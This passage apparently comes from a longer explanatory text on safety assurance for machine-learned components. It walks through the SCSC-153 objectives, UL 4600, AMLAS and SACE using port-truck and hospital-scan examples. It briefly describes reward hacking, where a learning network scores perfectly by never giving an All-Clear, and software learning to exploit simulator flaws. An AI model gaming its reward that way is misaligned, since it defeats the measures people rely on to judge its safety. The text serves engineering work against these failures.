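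The group used the example to sort problems into three classes by apparent difficulty, and planned to treat each class differently.

| Class of problem | What the group would write | Who would work on it |
|---|---|---|
| Close to solved | A precise statement of the need, with references to published solutions | Developers making new products, and regulators negotiating what to accept |
| Unclear how to solve | A statement of the need, or of what prevents one, with references to promising work | Applied researchers |
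| Perhaps unsolvable | A clear warning that the problem is currently intractable, with reasons, and abstract requirements for any solution | Basic researchers |

The main example of a problem close to being solved was checking that the images in a working hospital resemble those that developers used to train and test the network. They can differ in three ways. A new scanner might produce brighter images (covariate shift). The disease might become more common (prior probability shift). Doctors might learn that a growth they used to treat is harmless, which changes the right answer for the same image (concept shift). Techniques existed to detect all three, but nobody had settled how to use them adequately where safety was at stake. Concept shift seems the hardest to detect, because the images may look exactly as before and only the patients' later health would reveal the change.

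A hospital could also have a clinician check a sample of the answers. This measures how often the clinician and the network disagree, which equals the network's error rate only if the clinician is always right. A small sample can also miss rare errors, just as the port firm's recordings could miss every crouching worker.

Some safety cases would avoid the issue by claiming that the system only gives advice. Alexander and colleagues thought this claim was easy to make but harder to justify. The person receiving the advice needs an independent way to check it, and must not be blamed automatically if they reject it and something goes wrong. People may also stop checking once they trust the system.

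The group did not know how to make testing independent enough. A separate team should test the network on separate data, but it was unclear how separate they needed to be. If the training and test images came from the same hospital, for example, they might share peculiarities. The team would also need to know the correct answer for each image, which is difficult for the corrupted images that a good test should include.

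Testers of conventional software try to provoke familiar faults, such as a number too large for the computer to store. The group knew of no generally accepted list of typical faults for neural networks. Such a list would include adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small, carefully chosen change that makes a network give a wrong answer. It was also unclear how to measure whether tests had covered enough of the possible inputs, or how to be sure that a driver was ready to take over from an automated car. Another worry was that developers built neural networks with software libraries that had not been written to safety-critical standards. The group saw this as a problem with the market and thought suppliers might one day sell certified libraries.

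The class considered perhaps unsolvable included systems that keep learning while in use. Suppose the hospital let its network keep adjusting itself, and scored it by how few patients fell ill after an All-Clear. The network could get a perfect score by never giving an All-Clear, a failure known as reward hacking. If a network stops learning before release, engineers have a chance to find such behaviour before the network is used. A conventional program could monitor a network that keeps learning and block dangerous outputs, but a monitor strict enough to guarantee safety might also block many useful ones.

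Rival manufacturers' car designs might each be safe alone but dangerous in combination, as simple trading programs have been in flash crashes. A central authority could simulate all the designs together, but it would have to keep up with every software update and decide which manufacturer must change its car when two designs conflict.

Alexander and colleagues also doubted that anyone could safely deploy "anything of note" by solving only the problems in the easiest class. Companies were already testing cars on public roads, so by the group's reckoning they needed methods that did not yet exist.

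### Solutions that the group rejected

The group planned to publish rebuttals of proposals it considered invalid, including the idea that autonomous cars could prove their safety by accumulating road miles.

It was less dismissive of techniques that explain a network's individual decisions. These can help developers and accident investigators, but nobody could inspect enough explanations to be confident in the system's overall behaviour. That is true, although a few explanations can expose a fault. If they showed that the port detector was responding to orange jackets, the engineers would know they had a problem without inspecting thousands more.

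Alexander and colleagues argued that examining a machine as one examines a person, a more appealing proposal, relies on an assumption that fails for machine learning. A driving test lasts less than an hour and covers few of the situations a driver will meet, but it is useful because examiners can assume that someone who stops for a child in a red coat will also stop for one in a blue coat. As evidence that machine learning is different, they cited adversarial examples, in which a change that would not affect a person's answer completely changes the network's.

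Adversarial examples show that a pass in a test designed for people is weak evidence about a machine, which is a narrower conclusion than "invalid". Someone has to construct such an example deliberately, so its existence does not show how often a network will fail on ordinary inputs. The group accepted that a radically different kind of examination might work, but suspected that the approach might not be feasible at all.

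In *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, Alexander, Herbert and Kelly (2009) had given another reason to treat people and machines differently. They said that even following a written procedure takes interpretation and judgement, which the computers of the time could not supply. That argument is weaker now that general-purpose AI models can interpret loosely worded instructions. It still applies to the port detector, which only finds people in images.

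The same three researchers were also unwilling to assume that a human supervisor would make a machine safe. Operators of nuclear and chemical plants struggle to stay alert through long quiet periods and then have to intervene without enough recent practice. A remote supervisor of port trucks that almost never make mistakes would be in much the same position.

### Which problems have changed class

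Since 2018, guidance has advanced most clearly on how developers should test a network that stops learning before release. ISO now has a document on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and committees have drafted text on machine learning for IEC 61508 and the European railway software standard. Developers therefore have more agreed guidance on what to do, and that part of the problem is arguably close to solved. It remains unclear how much evidence is enough, as McDermid and colleagues acknowledged in 2024.

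The measurement of test coverage appears not to have advanced. In 2015, Alexander helped propose "situation coverage", a measure of how many of the situations a robot might meet appear in its tests. The University of York's *Research papers* page lists a May 2025 paper, co-written by Alexander, that applies the idea to a drone in a mine. Its title calls the work "an initial approach". One title is thin evidence, but it does not suggest that regulators are about to accept the method.

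One of the hardest problems was never likely to be solved. The group observed that no safety argument can fully cover dangers nobody has thought of, and this applies to bridges as much as to neural networks. Developers can avoid some of the other hard problems through design. The port firm can stop its detector from learning in service and retest it after each retraining, but if another company's driverless trucks share the yard, it cannot test every future version of their software.

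## How the group derived its safety objectives, 2019 to 2024

The British working group published its first guidance, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC-153), in January 2019. Alexander and colleagues called it a first step towards recognised good practice and released it as a "draft for discussion". It set out 22 objectives, all about the learned component and the software and hardware that run it. They considered these objectives necessary but not sufficient for a convincing safety argument, because they had not yet written any for the rest of the system.

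The group started with the learned component because they wanted comments on one set of objectives before writing three, and they thought people would find this part the easiest to engage with. The 2020 and 2022 editions (SCSC-153A and SCSC-153B) covered the whole system.

### Three levels

The group divides an autonomous system into three levels: the platform, the autonomy architecture and the computation. In the port, the truck is the platform. The detector, together with the software and chips that run it, is a computation. The autonomy architecture connects the detector to the rest of the truck and deals with the detector's failures. It might include a check that the camera is working and a monitor that rejects impossible outputs. A platform can contain several architectures, each with several computations.

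At the computation level, engineers mainly try to prevent faults. At the architecture level, they make sure the truck can tolerate the faults that remain. At the platform level, they define what the truck should and should not do.

The architecture level is particularly important for learned components. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022) expects even the best of them to have an error rate orders of magnitude higher than conventional safety-critical software, so one objective is that the architecture tolerates incorrect outputs. The guidance describes three designs that might achieve this:

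- A conventional program checks each output and runs the computation again if the output is invalid. A network that always gives the same answer to the same image would need a slightly altered image the second time.
- Several networks vote. If three networks each missed one person in 1,000, and did so independently, two or more would miss the same person only about three times in a million. But networks that learned from the same images may all miss the same crouching welder.
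- A conventional program provides behaviour that is always safe but performs poorly, such as stopping for any object. A switch selects it whenever the network's output looks unsafe. Engineers can then rest much of the safety argument on the conventional program and the switch.

### Projections and objectives

The group looked at each level from several viewpoints, which it calls projections, and wrote objectives for each projection. The computation level now has five. For the port detector, "experience" covers the training images, including whether the people who labelled them agreed on how to mark someone walking beside a bicycle. "Task" covers what the detector must do and how engineers measure its performance. "Algorithm" covers the choice of a neural network over other techniques. "Software" and "hardware" cover the programs and chips used in training and in the truck.

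Projections may overlap, and developers do not have to organise their work around them. The group warned against long discussions about, for instance, whether lane markings belong to the environment or to the items a vehicle interacts with.

| Level | Projections, with the number of objectives in 2022 | Total in 2019 | Total in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Experience 4, task 7, algorithm 4, software 2, hardware 2 | 22 | 19 |
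| Autonomy architecture | Tolerance 5, information provision 4, adaptation 2 | None yet | 11 |
| Platform | Behavioural specification 5, interacting items 3, people 4, environment 2 | None yet | 14 |
| All levels | | 22 | 44 |

The computation level lost three objectives when the group removed adaptation, a sixth projection in the first edition that covered changes to a network after it enters service. The group moved two of the objectives to the architecture level almost unchanged. The third had called for an appropriate level of commonality across a fleet. Running different software versions on different trucks protects the fleet against a single unknown fault, but it also keeps the known faults of older versions in use. Commonality is no longer a separate objective, and the group now discusses it under a platform objective about interactions with other systems.

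Each objective is a single sentence, followed by a discussion of why it matters and examples of how developers might meet it. The group included the examples only to show that developers could meet at least part of each objective. They are not means of compliance, and not necessarily the methods the group preferred. Most objectives in the first edition used "should". By 2022 they were plain statements, such as "Algorithm performance is measured objectively", which an engineer can put directly into a safety case as a claim.

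### Choosing a framework for the computation level

The group wanted some assurance that its objectives would not leave out an important topic. It therefore began by surveying six existing frameworks for thinking about learned components:

- **Adapted safety principles.** Ashmore and Lennon had revised the 4+1 principles for machine learning in 2017. They added a principle that developers should consider how a system with unpredictable behaviour affects its surroundings as it adapts.
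- **The Faria stack.** In a 2017 paper on how machine learning fails, Faria had used the five projections that the computation level has now.
- **Six viewpoints.** Douthwaite and Kelly had developed these for Bayesian networks, which are probabilistic models, but thought they would suit many kinds of AI.
- **Google's rubric.** This consists of 28 tests, seven in each of four categories. A team gets one point for doing a test by hand and another for automating it, and its overall score is that of its worst category. A team that automates every test except those for monitoring, and does none of those, scores zero.
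- **Ethical principles.** These follow the form of the 4+1 principles and deal with ethics only where it affects safety.
- **An outline safety case.** Burton and two colleagues had written this for automated driving. Its top claim is that the remaining risk from the object detector's shortcomings is acceptable.

At a meeting in York in April 2018, the group chose the Faria stack and extended it with the adaptation projection. Alexander and colleagues report the decision but give no reasons for it.

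They then mapped the other frameworks onto the stack by deciding which projection, if any, covered each part. For example, Burton's outline includes a claim that the training data reflect the conditions in which the system will operate. That claim belongs under experience, as do Google's tests of data.

The mapping gives one reason to prefer the stack. Nothing in the adapted safety principles matched the experience projection, even though Ashmore and Lennon had written them with machine learning in mind. Training data replace detailed requirements in a learned component, so a framework that did not treat training data separately would have been a poor basis for the objectives.

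### The items left over

The group kept a list, headed "Not Addressed", of everything that did not fit any projection. The absence of important items from this list was some evidence that the stack was complete. The list had two items in 2019.

The group set aside the principle that confidence should be in proportion to risk, because it applies to all safety assurance and not just to the computation level. This was reasonable, but it left the first edition with no way to vary the work according to risk, so the group had to return to the problem.

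The other was Burton's claim that the detector behaves uniformly across critical classes of situation. The group doubted that every learned component needed this, and said developers who did need it could add it as a requirement under the task projection. Uniform behaviour matters a great deal for the port truck, because a detector that misses every crouching worker can still have an excellent overall record. But a developer who did not already suspect the problem might never add the requirement.

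As a final check on the framework, the group compared the projections with the usual steps in software development and machine-learning projects. It found that every step belonged to at least one projection.

All these comparisons were coarse. For example, the group used only the four category headings of Google's rubric, not its 28 tests. The comparisons were also hard to keep up to date. When adaptation moved to the architecture level, the items that had matched it should have moved to the leftovers. Most did, but Burton's claim that the detector is robust to changes in the surrounding system disappeared from the comparison. The architecture objectives probably cover this claim, but the published mapping no longer shows where.

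### Deriving the other two levels

The group tried the same method at the platform level. It surveyed six more frameworks, including a safety report by the driverless car company Waymo, twelve safety elements from the US road safety regulator and an outline safety case from Uber. It adopted none of them and wrote its own four projections instead. Some of the frameworks were too specific to cars, and others dealt with system safety as a whole when the group wanted to concentrate on autonomy.

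When the group mapped the six frameworks onto these projections, nothing matched "interacting items", which covers things that work with the platform but are not part of it. For the port truck, this would include the maintenance computer, the servers that provide software updates and the other trucks in the fleet. The group decided that the frameworks had a gap, rather than that the projection was unnecessary, because such items can clearly cause accidents. For example, a technician might put a truck into a maintenance setting and forget to change it back.

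The architecture-level objectives have the weakest derivation. The group found no comparable frameworks to survey at this level and drew heavily on one earlier piece of work. The main support for these objectives comes from later comparisons of the full set with other guidance, including the University of York's online body of knowledge on autonomous systems and two guides, AMLAS and UL 4600.

The comparison also showed that all but four of the group's objectives matched something in York's body of knowledge. The four were the software and hardware objectives at the computation level, and the group kept them.

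### Checking the objectives against independent lists

The group tested the computation objectives against two published lists: the 1996 requirements for neural networks and the Waterloo researchers' analysis of ISO 26262. Alexander and colleagues say that neither comparison played a key part in deriving the objectives, which makes the lists a better test.

They judged that the objectives covered 12 of the 18 items in the 1996 list and 15 of the 18 in the automotive one, and ruled the rest out of scope. Most of those concerned the whole system, which the first edition did not cover, but one was about what managers and staff need to know about neural networks. The group has never covered staff competence, because it expects organisations to deal with that in their safety management systems.

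The group also checked whether each objective matched an item in either list, since an objective that appeared in neither might be unnecessary. All 19 objectives outside the adaptation projection appeared in both lists. But four of them, including the one on distribution shift, appeared in the 1996 comparison only as support for an item that the group had ruled out of scope. The evidence that these four are necessary therefore comes mostly from the automotive list.

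A match shows only that two documents deal with the same topic. "Data is acquired and controlled appropriately" would match almost any requirement about data, however strict. The group acknowledged a similar limit in its comparison with York's body of knowledge, noting that meeting an objective might not provide enough evidence for the matching item. The method is therefore good at finding missing topics, but it cannot show that meeting the objectives will make a system safe.

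### Distribution shift in a hospital

The group's objective on distribution shift, numbered COM1-4 since the adaptation projection moved, calls for developers to protect against the harm that can follow when a network's inputs in service differ from those used to develop it. The first edition covered only statistical differences, but by 2022 the group had added differences in meaning.

The group's fictitious imaging system outputs "All-Clear", "Treatment" or "Re-Image" after a scan. It could encounter covariate shift, prior probability shift and concept shift, the three kinds of shift from the 2018 paper. The figures below are invented to show how each one works.

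**Covariate shift** is a change in the images themselves. Suppose the development images have an average brightness of 100 on a scale of 0 to 255, with a standard deviation of 15, and the hospital buys a scanner whose images average 106. A single image with a brightness of 106 is unremarkable. But the average of a batch of 100 images has a standard deviation of only 1.5, so a batch average of 106 is four standard deviations above the development average. That would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 batches.

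The hospital could therefore check the average each day and set an alarm. The Safety Critical Systems Club notes that developers must balance false alarms against missed shifts in the data. If the hospital takes 100 scans a day and sets the alarm at three standard deviations, it will get a false alarm about once a year and have an 84% chance of noticing the new scanner on any given day. At two standard deviations the chance rises to 98%, but false alarms will come about every three weeks, and staff may start to ignore them.

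Even a genuine alarm does not prove that the network has become less accurate. Researchers have found statistical differences between training and test data that had no discernible effect on performance. The hospital would need to check the network's answers on images from the new scanner.

**Prior probability shift** is a change in how common each condition is. Suppose the network sends 95% of sick patients and 3% of healthy ones for treatment. For simplicity, assume it clears everyone else and never asks for a second scan. The table shows what happens if the disease becomes three times as common.

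| Per 10,000 patients | 2% are sick | 6% are sick |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients wrongly cleared | 10 | 30 |
| Healthy patients wrongly treated | 294 | 282 |
| All patients sent for treatment | 484 | 852 |
| Share of All-Clears that are wrong | 1 in 952 | 1 in 305 |

The network is exactly as good at its task as before, but an All-Clear is now about three times as likely to be wrong. A hospital that had accepted a risk of 1 in 950 would now face a higher one. This shift is fairly easy to notice because the share of patients sent for treatment rises from about 5% to 9%.

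**Concept shift** is a change in the right answer. Suppose 50 of the 484 patients sent for treatment have a type of growth that doctors have since found to be harmless. The images look the same and the network gives the same answers, so neither of the checks above would detect the change, and those 50 patients would receive unpleasant treatment they do not need.

Someone has to compare the answers with current medical knowledge. A clinician who reviewed 100 of the 10,000 answers at random would have only a 39% chance of seeing any of these patients. Reviewing 100 of the 484 "Treatment" answers would turn up about ten. The review works only if the clinician has heard about the new finding, so the hospital also needs someone to follow the research.

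### Complications with the comparison

The training images are often the wrong reference for the alarm. Developers may add extra examples of a rare disease so that the network learns to recognise it. If half of the training images show the disease, every real hospital will differ from them, and the alarm would sound constantly. The hospital needs a separate reference sample that resembles its ordinary patients.

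Data can also change meaning while their statistics stay the same. The group's example is a set of numbers spread evenly on either side of zero, all of which change sign. This could happen in a hospital if one input measured the difference between a patient's left and right lungs. A software update that swapped the two sides would not change the average or the spread, but every patient's value would have the wrong sign.

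A single unusual image is a different problem from a shift, and the group addresses it in an architecture objective, ARC1-2. The simplest check records the highest and lowest value of each measurement in the development data and rejects any input outside those limits. But an input can have values that are each within the limits and still impossible in combination. The group gives the example of irises, whose petals may be wide or short but are never very wide and very short at once.

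The computation objective is only about detecting a shift. What the hospital does next, such as sending every image to a clinician until engineers have investigated, is a matter for the other two levels, so an assessor has to look at all three. The group says that developers should consider every type of shift and provide appropriate protection. In practice, an assessor would probably want to see:

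- an analysis of how each kind of shift could arise at this hospital;
- the reference sample, with the reasons for choosing it;
- the alarm thresholds, with the results of trials that used images from a scanner new to the network;
- a plan for clinicians to review answers, with the number of cases and the reason for that number;
- instructions for responding to an alarm, and records showing that staff follow them.

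The guidance does not specify how large a shift the hospital must detect, how quickly it must do so, or how many answers a clinician should review. The group has agreed on the objective, but the hospital must justify its own means of meeting it.

### What changed after people used the objectives

Between 2020 and 2022, people applied the second edition to "a number of projects", according to the Safety Critical Systems Club, and this led to modest changes. The group clarified that, under one platform objective, developers define acceptably safe behaviour for the platform. This made the next objective, PLT1-3, unnecessary, so the group deleted it but kept its number with a note. A safety case that cites PLT1-4 from the old edition therefore still refers to the right objective. The group lists no new objectives among its changes, so the 2020 edition presumably had 45.

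The group also reworded ARC1-2 to cover reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. The old wording, "training, test and verification data", suggested a network that learns from labelled examples. If the port firm used reinforcement learning to teach its truck to plan routes, the truck would practise in a simulator and there might be no such data. The objective now refers to "training inputs" instead.

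The port firm would then have to show that its simulator was realistic enough. If the simulated quay had no kerb, for example, the truck might learn to cut across the place where the real kerb stands. Software often learns to exploit such flaws because doing so can bring high rewards. The group suggests using one simulator for training and another for evaluation, much as developers keep test images separate from training images, but it accepts that maintaining two would be expensive.

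New research made the group more cautious about some methods. In 2019 it thought that measures of neuron activation were "likely to be helpful" in judging whether tests had covered enough of a neural network. By 2022 it said only that they "may offer helpful insights", and added that they were not directly equivalent to the coverage measures for conventional software. Such corrections are easier when a method is only an example. If the group had made these measures compulsory in 2019, developers might have spent three years producing evidence of doubtful value.

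### Tailoring the effort to the risk

The first edition treated a warehouse cleaning robot and a driverless lorry alike. The group listed this as a known problem, and in 2022 it added advice on tailoring the work to the risk.

Standards can adjust their requirements to the level of risk by dropping some objectives for less critical software, as DO-178C does, or by calling for different techniques at each level. The group rejected the first approach. Every system has to meet all the objectives, but a low-risk one can do so with less effort and evidence. Developers should list any plausible technique they did not use and explain why. The group expects very strong reasons for a high-risk system.

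This is stricter than the first edition, which let developers argue that an objective did not apply to them. Now they can argue only that superficial coverage of an objective is enough.

Developers must set a separate criticality level for each platform, architecture and computation. If the port firm fits a laser scanner that stops the truck for any object, it can argue that its detector needs a lower level than the truck as a whole. It still has to meet all 19 computation objectives for the detector, but an assessor should accept less evidence for each. A highly critical detector inside a less critical architecture would be very unusual.

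The group's reasons for keeping every objective are not very strong. It cites how it derived them and the comparisons with other guidance. Those comparisons show that the topics are widely relevant, but not that a slow cleaning robot needs to address all 44. The rule does make it harder to overlook something, because a developer who has to write even two sentences about deliberate attacks on the robot must think about them.

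### The trouble with "appropriate"

One objective reads, in full, "The test environment is appropriate." An auditor could hardly fail a firm on that sentence without applying a standard from elsewhere. The group says it uses words such as "appropriate" and "suitable" only occasionally, but 12 of the 44 objectives contain one of them or a variant. Others rely on "reasonable" or "sufficient", which raise the same difficulty.

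The Safety Critical Systems Club defends these words as necessary in guidance that applies to every industry. It expects users to describe and justify how they have interpreted them in their own case.

This does give an auditor something to check. Suppose the port firm writes that its test environment is appropriate if it includes every combination of three kinds of weather, two kinds of lighting and four postures, with at least 100 people in each. That makes 24 combinations and at least 2,400 people, which the auditor can count. The auditor can also ask why the firm chose four postures and whether crouching is one of them.

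But the objectives provide no way to decide whether 100 people are enough. Another firm could choose ten, give its reasons and claim to meet the same objective. A well-informed assessor might reject the claim, but a less experienced one might not, and neither firm could know the outcome in advance. The group's reply therefore works for guidance that helps engineers organise their thinking. It is less convincing if the objectives are to become recognised good practice, because a firm following such practice should seldom have to argue its case from the beginning.

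British law also relies on a vague phrase, "reasonably practicable", but courts and HSE have made its meaning more definite over decades of cases. The meaning of "appropriate" could become more definite in the same way if regulators published decisions on what they had accepted. The group left detailed certification questions out of the guidance because they differ between industries.

### Limited evidence from use

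In 2019 the group said that nobody had yet put its safety objectives to practical use. Three years later, after the projects, it still judged that the objectives had a much stronger theoretical basis than a practical one, and that they were not yet "proven through use". It expected to change the objectives, and especially the examples, as people gained experience.

The projects showed that engineers could apply the objectives, and they led to changes in the text where the wording needed improvement. The group did not report whether the resulting systems were safer. Finding out would require a comparison with similar systems developed without the guidance.

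SACE, the University of York's guidance on autonomous systems in complex environments, recommends that readers be aware of SCSC-153B as a complementary source of best practice. This is some evidence of professional acceptance of the objectives, though it is not recognition in HSE's sense and several of the group's members had ties to York.

### The fourth edition and the successor group

The Safety Critical Systems Club's fourth edition, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (SCSC-153C), is dated 2 February 2024. Its stated aim is still to give clear and practical guidance for every industry, and its abstract keeps the passage about terms such as "appropriate".

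A day earlier, the working group had issued the comparisons with other guidance as a separate document. They correspond to the third edition, so anyone relying on them to show that the fourth edition is complete has to check that the relevant objectives have not changed.

The successor Safe AI Working Group appears to have a wider remit, since the SCSC page that still presented the third edition in May 2026 was headed "Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group". The page's welcome message still used the group's old name. It is unclear whether the successor has published its own guidance.

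## Guides that ask for a safety case, 2020 to 2026

The British working group set objectives and let developers choose the form of their argument that they had met them. Three other guides set out what such an argument should contain. UL 4600, an American consensus standard published in 2020, lists the topics that a safety case for an autonomous product must address. AMLAS (2021) and SACE (2022), both from the University of York, give engineers a process to follow and argument outlines to complete. AMLAS covers a machine-learned component, and SACE covers the whole system.

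The differences are easiest to see with a single hazard, in which the detector on the port firm's truck misses a worker in poor light and the truck keeps moving. The yard has floodlights, but on winter afternoons the daylight fades before they come on. For about half an hour, a worker in dark overalls barely stands out against the tarmac.

### The vote on UL 4600

UL 4600 grew out of an event that Underwriters Laboratories, a non-profit standards body, hosted in April 2018, a month after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, Mike Wagner of the safety company Edge Case Research gave a talk there, and Underwriters Laboratories began discussing a standard with him. His colleague Philip Koopman became the lead technical contributor. A panel of 31 experts approved the 281-page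 text after hundreds of comments, and Underwriters Laboratories published it on 1 April 2020.

Companies such as Nissan, Aurora and Uber had members on the panel that voted on UL 4600, so firms were voting on a standard for their own products. But the panel also included an insurer, academics, a consumer group and the US Department of Transportation, and its rules require a range of interests to be represented. The vote gave UL 4600 a formal standing that the British group's guidance never had, although it did not amount to recognition by a regulator.

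The panel standardised the safety case rather than the vehicle. UL states that the standard contains no pass mark for safety and sets no acceptable level of risk. A product counts as "safe" if its remaining risk is acceptable as the safety case defines it. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that this lets the people who write the case decide what "safe" means. One prompt encourages them to add up the risk from all hazards, which would matter in the port, where forty hazards might each look negligible but be unacceptable in total.

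### Five grades of prompt

Each clause of UL 4600 states a requirement, followed by a list of "prompt elements" that give more detail on what the safety case should address. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) lists five kinds of prompt, which work broadly as follows.

| Prompt | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
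| Mandatory | Address it in every safety case |
| Required | Address it unless it cannot apply to this product |
| Highly recommended | Follow it, or give reasons for leaving it out |
| Recommended | Treat it as optional good practice |
| Pitfall | Check that the safety case avoids this known mistake |

Koopman described UL 4600 as a list of "Did you think of that?" questions. They range from lightning striking a moving vehicle to black tyre treads on a freshly paved black road. Developers can skip the questions that don't matter for their product. They also have to add their own, because the scope of the third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient".

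For the worker at dusk, the relevant claim is that the truck's perception works acceptably well. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) reports that the draft the panel voted on called for at least two figures to support such a claim, the false negative rate (how often the system misses something real) and the false positive rate (how often it reports something that is not there). The port firm could supply both from its 3,000 recordings of people in the yard, and its false negative rate would be zero.

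That figure would hide the problem. Half an hour is about 2% of a day, so if the firm recorded people evenly around the clock, only about 60 of the 3,000 recordings show dusk. If the system misses no one in those 60, the firm can claim a miss rate at dusk below about 1 in 20, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the whole set. The standard's long lists of unusual operating conditions give the engineers a good chance of noticing this, but the engineers would still have to decide for themselves how low the miss rate at dusk should be.

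### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 also requires developers to keep testing the safety case after the product enters service, using safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the developers must treat the claim as false.

If the port firm has fitted its trucks with the backup laser scanner, it could count how often the scanner stops a truck for a person the detector missed. If the firm runs ten trucks and each meets a person once an hour, there will be about five encounters every dusk. The scanner would then record a miss every four days on average if the miss rate were 1 in 20, and every 200 days if it were 1 in 1,000. The firm would know within a few weeks if its claim about dusk was badly wrong, probably before anyone got hurt.

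This is a leading indicator, meaning it can warn of accidents before they happen. Lagging indicators count accidents and near misses. The standard does not accept lagging indicators alone, and it highly recommends that developers compare the predictions from leading indicators with actual accidents. Developers must also consider whether each software update needs new indicators, and record which version of the product generated the data.

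Indicators can test assumptions as well as performance. In a talk to mine safety specialists, Fratrik and Nneji (2020) listed questions for indicators, including whether the assumptions in the safety case are true. For example, the port firm might have assumed that the lamps come on before the light falls below a certain level. A light meter on the truck would show whether they do.

Ratiu and colleagues, three of whom worked for companies in the Volkswagen group, also considered how the method could fail. A claim can be false while its indicator stays within the threshold. For example, if heavy rain blinds the scanner as well as the camera, the firm will record no misses. A large safety case also has too many claims for each to have an indicator, and a warning may come too late for anyone to respond. The researchers propose "meta-indicators" to monitor the indicators. One would trigger if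 an accident happened without any warning from the indicators lower in the argument, so the firm would learn that its indicators were inadequate only after the accident.

### Who assesses the safety case

UL 4600 calls for a self-assessment and an independent assessment. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a member of the panel, experts on the development team assess the technical substance, and an independent assessor then mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable.

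The assessor may be an employee of the developer, though Koopman encourages companies to use an outside body. The company gets no special certificate for passing and doesn't have to publish anything. The assessor reports how far the company conforms to the standard but not what is in the safety case.

This arrangement protects trade secrets and probably made the standard easier for companies to accept. Under it, the independent assessor could confirm that the port firm has made a claim about perception, given both error rates and included a link to the test results. But the people who built the detector would mainly be the ones to judge whether 60 recordings are enough for dusk.

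### The six stages of AMLAS

UL 4600 provides criteria for judging a safety case. It prescribes little of the process for producing one, although it requires some specific work, such as keeping a log of hazards. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) sets out a process that divides the work on a learned component into six stages.

| Stage | What engineers do | What the stage produces |
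|---|---|---|
| 1. Assurance scoping | Describe the system, its surroundings and the component's role | The safety requirements that the component has to meet |
| 2. Safety requirements | Translate these into requirements that suit machine learning | Requirements for performance and robustness, with evidence that they are valid |
| 3. Data management | Decide what the data must contain, then collect and check them | Justified data requirements, and separate data for development, internal testing and verification |
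| 4. Model learning | Choose a type of model, train it and test it | The model, a log of the decisions made, and internal test results |
| 5. Model verification | Test the model on data that its developers have not used | Verification results and a log of how the testers obtained them |
| 6. Model deployment | Integrate the model and test it within the system | A log of erroneous behaviour and the results of integration tests |

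Every stage also produces a piece of the safety case. York supplies an argument pattern for each stage, which is a diagram of claims with blanks for the component's details. One claim might be that the verification data meet a stated data requirement. The engineers fill in the requirement and attach the evidence.

The port firm would begin with the requirement that the detector recognises any person at 20 metres or more. In Stage 2 it might decide that the detector may miss no more than 1 person in 1,000 in any light down to 10 lux, roughly the level on a lamplit street. In Stage 3 the engineers would have to ask whether their data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Their 60 dusk recordings would clearly be too few, because the firm would need about 3,000 to verify a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 at dusk alone. In Stage 5 the testers would report results for dusk separately, and in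 Stage 6 the engineers would check what the truck does when the light drops below 10 lux.

AMLAS makes it much harder to overlook a gap between a requirement and the data, but someone still has to write the requirement about light in Stage 2. If nobody thinks of dusk at that stage, the engineers can carry out the next four stages very well and still have a detector that fails at dusk. The firm also has to supply the figures of 1 in 1,000 and 10 lux.

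In an early application close to this example, Borg and colleagues used AMLAS in 2022 to write a complete safety case for the learned component of a pedestrian emergency braking system. The system ran only in a simulator and in deliberately simple conditions, so the work showed that engineers could complete the process, but it did not show that they could do so for a busy yard.

### SACE and the whole system

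York's second guide, SACE, covers where the component's requirements come from. The University of York's *New system-level guidance on assuring the safety of autonomous systems published* (2022) explains that the AMLAS safety case fits into the larger SACE safety case. The current edition is Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. It has eight stages, which engineers may repeat several times as the design changes.

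| Stage | What it produces, besides a completed argument pattern |
|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | A definition of what the system does by itself, a model of where it operates, and a set of operating scenarios |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | An analysis of the system's decisions and a validated list of hazardous scenarios |
| 3. Safe operating concept | A specification of how the system must operate to keep those scenarios safe |
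| 4. Safety requirements | Validated requirements for each level of the design |
| 5. Design | A design at each level, with reasons for the choices |
| 6. Hazardous failures | A list of failures the design could introduce, with measures against them |
| 7. Operation out of context | Evidence that the system recognises the limits of its operating domain, and a strategy for reducing risk beyond them |
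| 8. Verification | A verification strategy, justified tests and their results |

In Stage 1, the engineers must describe the operating domain in enough detail. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot. If its engineers list "doors" without their material, they may not notice that a laser sensor can fail to detect a translucent door. The port firm's "floodlit at night" is also too vague, because it does not state when night begins. Too much detail is also a problem, because the number of combinations soon becomes too large to analyse.

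Stage 2 describes a hazard by combining an operating scenario, the relevant state of the environment and a decision by the system. At the port, for example, a truck might approach a walkway that a worker is crossing, in light below 50 lux, and decide to continue. Engineers can then deal with the hazard in ways that do not involve the detector. The simplest would be to switch the lamps on earlier. The safe operating concept in Stage 3 could also limit the trucks to 8 km/h in poor light. At that speed a truck stops in about 3 metres instead of 11, so the detector no longer has to recognise a worker 20 metres away.

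Stage 7 applies if the lamps fail altogether. The truck would then need a way to detect that it had left its operating domain, such as a light sensor, and a safe response. Stopping immediately might be right in an open part of the yard but wrong across a fire lane.

No list of scenarios for an open environment can be complete, so Hawkins and colleagues recommend that a range of experienced people review the scenarios, perhaps using simulations. They also recommend that engineers compare the scenarios with data from systems in operation. In the port, a week of winter video from the yard would probably show the difference between daylight and floodlit conditions.

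SACE covers only the work before deployment, so it has no equivalent of the indicators in UL 4600. It also assumes that somebody has already provided an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe", and it does not address the additional problems of several autonomous systems working together, such as a fleet of trucks at a port.

### Adelard's templates and their defeaters

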